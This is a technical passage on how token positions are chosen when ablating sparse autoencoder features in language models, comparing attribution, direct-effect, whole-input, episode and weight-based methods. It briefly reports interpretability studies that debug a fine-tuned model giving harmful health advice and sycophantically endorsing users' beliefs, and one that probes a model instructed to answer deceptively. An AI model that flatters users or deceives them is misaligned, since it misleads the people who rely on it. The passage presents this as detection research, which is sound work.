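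The last objection is that averaging takes more compute. At 20 tokens per feature, a dictionary of 16,384 features requires about 330,000 ablations instead of 16,384. Each ablation can take fairly little compute, though, because it doesn't affect earlier tokens. A researcher who reads the output only at the ablated token can store the computation for the earlier tokens and rerun just that one position through the remaining layers. Most studies also don't need the whole dictionary.

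Gradient estimates can reduce the computation further, but only for some readouts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* used the log-probability of an answer as the readout and found that the estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. The method would fail for KL divergence, whose first-order term is zero, so measuring an average KL divergence requires real ablations or a second-order estimate.

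Noël proposes choosing between a distribution, an activation-weighted mean and an average within a given context by testing which is most stable across dictionaries with equal compute. Stability can't be the only criterion. Features in the same dictionary can differ a thousandfold in how often they fire. If their firing rates were similar across dictionaries, a ranking by the mean over all tokens could be very stable while mostly reflecting how common each feature is. That ranking would suit someone asking which features most affect a typical page of text, but not someone asking what a feature does when it fires.

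## Choosing tokens by task or attribution, and methods that choose none

Ablating a feature at its peak token and averaging the effect over the tokens where it fires both use the feature's own activation to choose tokens. A researcher can instead choose the token based on the task, or on an estimate of how much the ablation will change the output. They can also avoid choosing a token by removing the feature from a whole text at once or by working out its effect from the model's weights.

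### Positions set by the prompt

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers studying how it does this read the output at the last token. They might ablate a feature there, or at an earlier word with a known role, such as the second "John". Activation patching experiments often choose token positions by their role in the task like this.

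A position determined by the prompt is the same for every dictionary, but the feature may be inactive there. A zero effect at the last token shows only that the model didn't use the feature at that position in that prompt.

Most of the evidence on how token positions affect results comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, and often the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a task. To test one, researchers typically ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that such a test involves, including which token positions to ablate. Of seven earlier studies they reviewed, three ablated at specific tokens, three at all tokens, and one used specific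 tokens to find its circuit but all tokens to evaluate it.

Miller and colleagues then retested a well-known circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2. The circuit specifies positions as well as components, and its discoverers had reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Ablating at every position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered this score. When they kept the specified positions but ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%. A higher score isn't always better, because a score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

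Scores also vary a lot between prompts when the position is fixed. With the original method, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. These results are for attention heads and MLPs, so they don't show how much the choice of position would matter for an SAE feature.

### What pooling over positions hides

Automatic circuit-finding methods usually sum a connection's scores over all positions before deciding whether to keep it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured two problems with this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

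One problem is that positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections twice, once using absolute scores throughout and once letting positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, but by only 3.9% between rankings made with the same method from different subsets of the data.

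The other problem is that many small scores can add up to more than one large score. Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of the absolute scores over positions with the largest single score. The top 1% under the two measures differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% between subsets. This comes fairly close to testing whether the largest effect at one token and the total effect over a text pick out the same components, and for these short prompts they mostly do. The lists could differ more for long passages, where a component can accumulate more small effects.

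Keeping positions separate gave smaller circuits. On a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some of this reduction may come from how connections are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position even if it matters at only one.

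Prompts of different lengths are harder to align. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had a language model write and apply the labels. When it was also given the tokens that most influenced the output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. Scores within a span are still added together, so they can cancel. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, which is reasonable for a test set but not for ordinary web text.

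### Activation times gradient

Attribution estimates an ablation's effect without running it. For a readout $M$, such as a logit difference, the estimate for removing feature $f$ at token $t$ is

$$\hat{\Delta}_f(t) = -\,a_f(t)\,\big(\nabla_{h_t} M \cdot d_f\big) .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_t} M$ gives the direction in which a small change to the residual stream at $t$ would raise $M$ fastest. One forward and one backward pass compute it for every position in the text, and multiplying it by each decoder direction gives an estimate for every feature. The researcher can then use $|\hat{\Delta}_f(t)|$ to rank the tokens for one feature, or the features at one token, and run real ablations on the highest-ranked. Unlike the peak-token convention, this ranking accounts for the model's sensitivity as well as the activation.

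The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant while the feature is removed. Suppose the readout is a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the feature contributes all of $x = 6$. The output is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop from ablation is 0.015. Ablation actually lowers the output to 0.5, a drop about 34 times as large. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points during the removal. Five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.498, almost exactly the true drop, but each point requires another pass through the model.

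Ranking by attribution will therefore miss tokens where the model relies heavily on a feature but the gradient is flat. It will also tend to put tokens with overestimated effects near the top. Ablating the feature at the tokens the researcher checks corrects the overestimates there, but can't recover the tokens that the ranking missed. Even a perfect ranking would select tokens for their large effects, so the average over the top ten would be a poor estimate of the effect when the feature fires on a typical token.

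### Attribution at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution at OpenAI to find features behind unwanted behaviour. Their SAEs typically have 2 million features, far too many to ablate one by one. For a completion with log-loss $L$, meaning how improbable the model finds it, they estimate the effect of replacing the activation along a feature's direction with its average:

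$$\delta_f(t) = -\big(\nabla_{h_t} L \cdot d_f\big)\,\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_f\big) ,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average residual stream over many prompts. A positive value means that removing the direction should make the completion less likely.

This formula measures how far $h_t$ points along $d_f$, without using the SAE's encoder. That projection can be well above average even at a token where the feature doesn't fire. For example, another feature with activation 10 and a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to $d_f$ contributes 3 by itself. The score therefore describes a direction in the residual stream more than the feature as the SAE computes it.

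Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_f(t)$ over all tokens of the prompt, so they use attribution to choose features rather than tokens. They then take the difference between a completion that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, both sampled from the same model and prompt. This removes much of what the completions share.

In one case study, OpenAI's researchers had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and it had begun to misbehave in other ways too. They used 35 pairs of completions to select the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. In the other case study, a model sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. They tested the features by steering, which means adding or suppressing a direction while the model writes, and had GPT-5 grade the results. They compared these features with 100 others chosen by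 their difference in activation between the misaligned model and an aligned one. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both studies, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. GPT-5 described the texts on which the feature fires most strongly as long political arguments and emotional public commentary, but the steered completions as provocative and incendiary. Someone who ablated the feature at its maximum-activation token would probably have been looking at a political essay rather than bad health advice or flattery. Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but ablating it on the original prompts would test more directly whether the model had relied on it there.

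### Gradients without activations

A gradient alone shows which features could change the output, while attribution also accounts for whether they were active. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". They calculated how sensitive the margin between the two answers was to each feature at the last token of the prompt, ranked the features by this gradient alone, and then ablated them.

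They compared this ranking with one based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads truth from the model's activations. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in longer versions of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

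The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights flipped 6.1% of the answers. Choosing 16 features by combining alignment with activation raised this to 17.6%. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and it doesn't compare gradients with attribution directly.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that the number of flipped answers peaked when they removed around 96 shared features, then fell as they removed more, because lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Their gradient ranking uses absolute values, so it doesn't separate features that push towards "True" from those that push towards "False". A signed attribution score could separate them before ablation.

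### Tokens with the largest direct effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, chose tokens by a measure even closer to the outcome, an attention head's direct effect. This is the amount the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. They used the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, since a head does little at most tokens.

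Rushing and Nanda then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If nothing else changed, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower the correct logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. Self-repair was common in later layers but very uneven. For some heads, the direct effect at a token had no clear relationship to the actual change in the logit.

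Choosing tokens by direct effect introduces a bias. A head that strongly supports the right answer is likely to have company, because other components often support it as well. The head's output then points the same way as much of the residual stream, so removing it makes the whole vector shorter. The model's final normalisation divides by the vector's size, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this normalisation, the change in the correct logit $z$ is

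$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE} .$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.306$, so the logit falls by only 0.106. If $S/S'$ is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.088, and the head appears harmful.

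Rushing and Nanda suggest that selecting tokens with a large direct effect exaggerates this shrinkage. For one head in Pythia-160M, the vector became shorter at 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, at 99% when they used its average output, and at every selected token when they used zero. The total effect of ablation may therefore fall unusually far short of the direct effect at the tokens this method selects. This bias can't explain all the self-repair they found, because many heads in Pythia-1B also showed self-repair on average over a million tokens that weren't selected by direct effect.

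Zero-ablating an SAE feature usually removes much less than zero-ablating a head, so the normalisation may matter less. But ablating a feature at its peak could give similarly biased results if other features that support the same prediction are also strongly active there.

### Removing the feature everywhere

To avoid selecting tokens, a researcher can subtract $a_f(t)\,d_f$ at every token of a text, run the model once, and add up the changes in its predictions:

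$$E_{\text{whole}}(f) = \sum_{u} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_u \,\|\, p'_u\big) .$$

Here $p'_u$ is the prediction at position $u$ when the feature is removed from the whole text. Bricken and colleagues remove features this way too, but examine each token's change separately. Because the feature is removed everywhere at once, a text with fifty firings takes one run instead of fifty.

Li's comparison of SAEs from different seeds does the same with images. A match passes if its error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two ablations' effects is at most half the size of the first effect. A matched feature with the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

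| Image model and layer | Features active per image token | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-width SAE | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

The pass rate depends less on the threshold than on the setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass falls from 12% to 7.5% with a threshold of 0.1 and rises to 16% with a threshold of 0.5. For the half-width SAE, the shares at the same two thresholds are 61% and 75%. When Li matched features to SAEs whose directions had stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. Layer 6 has the most layers after it and the SAEs with the most active features, so the table doesn't show which of these lowers its pass rate.

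One-to-one matches might fail because a feature in one SAE corresponds to several in another. Li therefore tried replacing the match with a combination of up to eight features, but this barely helped. For the half-width SAE, the number of passing pairs rose from 1,790 to 1,795. Later layers can also magnify a small difference. One pair had already shown this on earlier images, and on a new set of images its error grew from 0.178 at the layer where Li removed the features to 0.451 at the output.

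Whole-input ablation still gives some inputs more weight than others. Li sums squared changes over all images, so an image on which the feature has twice the effect counts four times as much. Texts in which the feature fires often or strongly will similarly dominate a summed KL divergence.

### Ablating a whole episode

Some features, such as one for the topic of a paragraph, stay active for many tokens in a row. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) treat each unbroken run of tokens where a feature is active as a unit, which they call an episode. If an episode runs from token $s$ to token $e$, they remove everything along the feature's direction from $s$ to $e-1$ and leave the last token alone.

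They wanted to know why a layer's activations at distant tokens resemble each other, so they measured the average dot product between the edited vectors and the vector at $e$. In each model, they studied only the deepest layer with an available SAE. They used the 500 longest episodes from that layer's 400 most persistent features, with at most two episodes per feature. Removing one persistent feature reduced the resemblance by 3% to 13% across five models and two collections of text. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the episode but didn't persist reduced it by less than 1%.

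This measures something different from an effect on the model's predictions. The edit and the readout are at the same layer, and the change at each token works out as

$$-\,(h_t \cdot d_f)\,(h_e \cdot d_f) .$$

$h_t$ denotes the layer's activations after standardisation. One could calculate this from stored vectors without rerunning the model. One would expect a reduction when both vectors point along $d_f$, and the reduction doesn't show that any later layer uses the feature.

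The same edit would be useful if its effect were measured in the model's output. A researcher could remove a topic feature throughout a paragraph and measure how well the model predicts the next paragraph. Ablating the feature only at its peak might change almost nothing, because the model could still get the topic from the rest of the paragraph. But Cagnetta and Acevedo's choice of episodes favours features that persist, so a result from a similar sample wouldn't apply to features that fire on isolated words.

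### Why single removals don't add up

In a model with several layers, removing a feature from every token in a text at once can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing it from each token separately.

Suppose the feature fires at two tokens, indicating at each that the text is in French, and a later prediction depends on getting this information from at least one of them. Removing the feature at only one token changes nothing, because attention can use the other, but removing it at both ruins the prediction. The effects of the two separate removals therefore add up to zero, even though the model depends on the feature. If the prediction instead requires the information from both tokens, either removal ruins it, and the sum counts the same damage twice.

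The numbers would fail to add up even if the model responded to every edit in proportion to its size. Let $g_v(t,u)$ be the rate at which the logit of next token $v$ at position $u$ changes as $h_t$ moves along $d_f$. If the researcher removes the feature everywhere, the KL divergence at $u$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p_u}\Big[\sum_{t \le u} a_f(t)\, g_v(t,u)\Big] .$$

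The variance of a sum includes covariances between its terms, which are missed when each removal is measured separately. Suppose each of two removals gives a KL divergence of 0.02 at the same later position. If they shift the logits in the same way, removing both gives 0.08, because the shift doubles and KL divergence grows with its square. If the shifts are uncorrelated, the result is 0.04, and if they are exactly opposite, it is zero.

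The comparison also depends on the token positions at which the researcher measures the output. An average over firing tokens often includes only the change at the ablated token, while whole-input ablation also includes changes at later tokens. A fair comparison would add up the changes at all later positions for each single-token ablation.

Self-repair is another reason to expect a mismatch, since a component that compensates for one missing contribution may be unable to compensate for many. Rushing and Nanda's evidence concerns attention heads, and SAE features could behave differently. To check a particular feature, a researcher can compute and report the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects on a few passages. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, this ratio would be exactly 1, because removing the feature at one position affects only the prediction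 at that position.

### Reading the weights

The feature's decoder direction is fixed, so one can also estimate its effect on the output without using any text. Liu and Deng did this to identify their semantic features, which promote coherent groups of tokens. On average over layers, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were semantic.

In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features met this criterion in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Liu and Deng also made the opposite comparison, between a feature's encoder and the model's initial vectors for input tokens. On that measure, many early Llama features were semantic, but almost none were after the first third of the model. Early features therefore seem to detect input words, while late features seem to help determine the next word.

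In the Gemma models, the two comparisons gave similar results, with high rates in both early and late layers. Because these models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, an early feature that appears to promote "ice" may only be detecting that token in the input.

Liu and Deng read a feature's role in attention from the weights too. Each attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones. They pass two decoder directions through the next layer's query and key matrices, which gives a query vector $q_f$ for feature $f$ and a key vector $k_g$ for feature $g$, and calculate

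$$s_{fg} = \frac{q_f \cdot k_g}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} ,$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. A high score means that a token where $f$ is active should attend strongly to an earlier token where $g$ is active.

Transcoders allow a similar calculation between features in different layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. If $w_g$ is the encoder vector of a feature $g$ in a later transcoder, then $w_g \cdot d_f$ measures how strongly the earlier feature $f$ pushes $g$ towards firing. Multiplying by $a_f(t)$ gives the size of this effect at token $t$, ignoring normalisation.

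All of these calculations follow direct paths. Liu and Deng's output score treats a feature in an early layer as if its direction went straight to the logits, although many attention and MLP layers may transform it first. Their attention score stops at the next layer. A feature that works by activating an MLP ten layers later could appear to have no effect by either measure. A chain of transcoder features can follow some of these longer paths, but whether a later feature fires depends on the rest of the text.

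The weights also don't show how often a feature fires, how strongly, or with which other features. The normalisation is another approximation, because the weight-based score normalises the feature's direction by itself, while on real text the model divides by the size of the entire residual stream. The weights can therefore suggest which output to watch when ablating a feature, but they can't be used to predict how large the change will be at any token.

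### Matching the method to the question

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position fixed by the task | Does the model use the feature at this point in this task? | One run per feature and prompt | Misses features that act at other positions or in other kinds of text |
| Attribution, then ablation | Which features or tokens matter most for this output? | One forward and one backward pass per text, then one run per ablation | Favours large estimated effects and misses those with a flat gradient |
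| Largest direct effect, then ablation | What happens where a component most strongly supports the right answer? | One pass per text to rank tokens, then one run per ablation | Selects tokens where other components may agree, which can hide part of the loss |
| Whole-input ablation | How much do the predictions in this text depend on the feature? | One run per feature and text | Gives most weight to texts with many or strong firings |
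| Episode ablation, read at the output | How much does later text depend on a sustained firing? | One run per episode | Favours persistent features if the researcher selects long episodes |
| Weights alone | What does the feature's direction feed into directly? | No runs on text | Omits indirect paths through later layers, and how often the feature fires |
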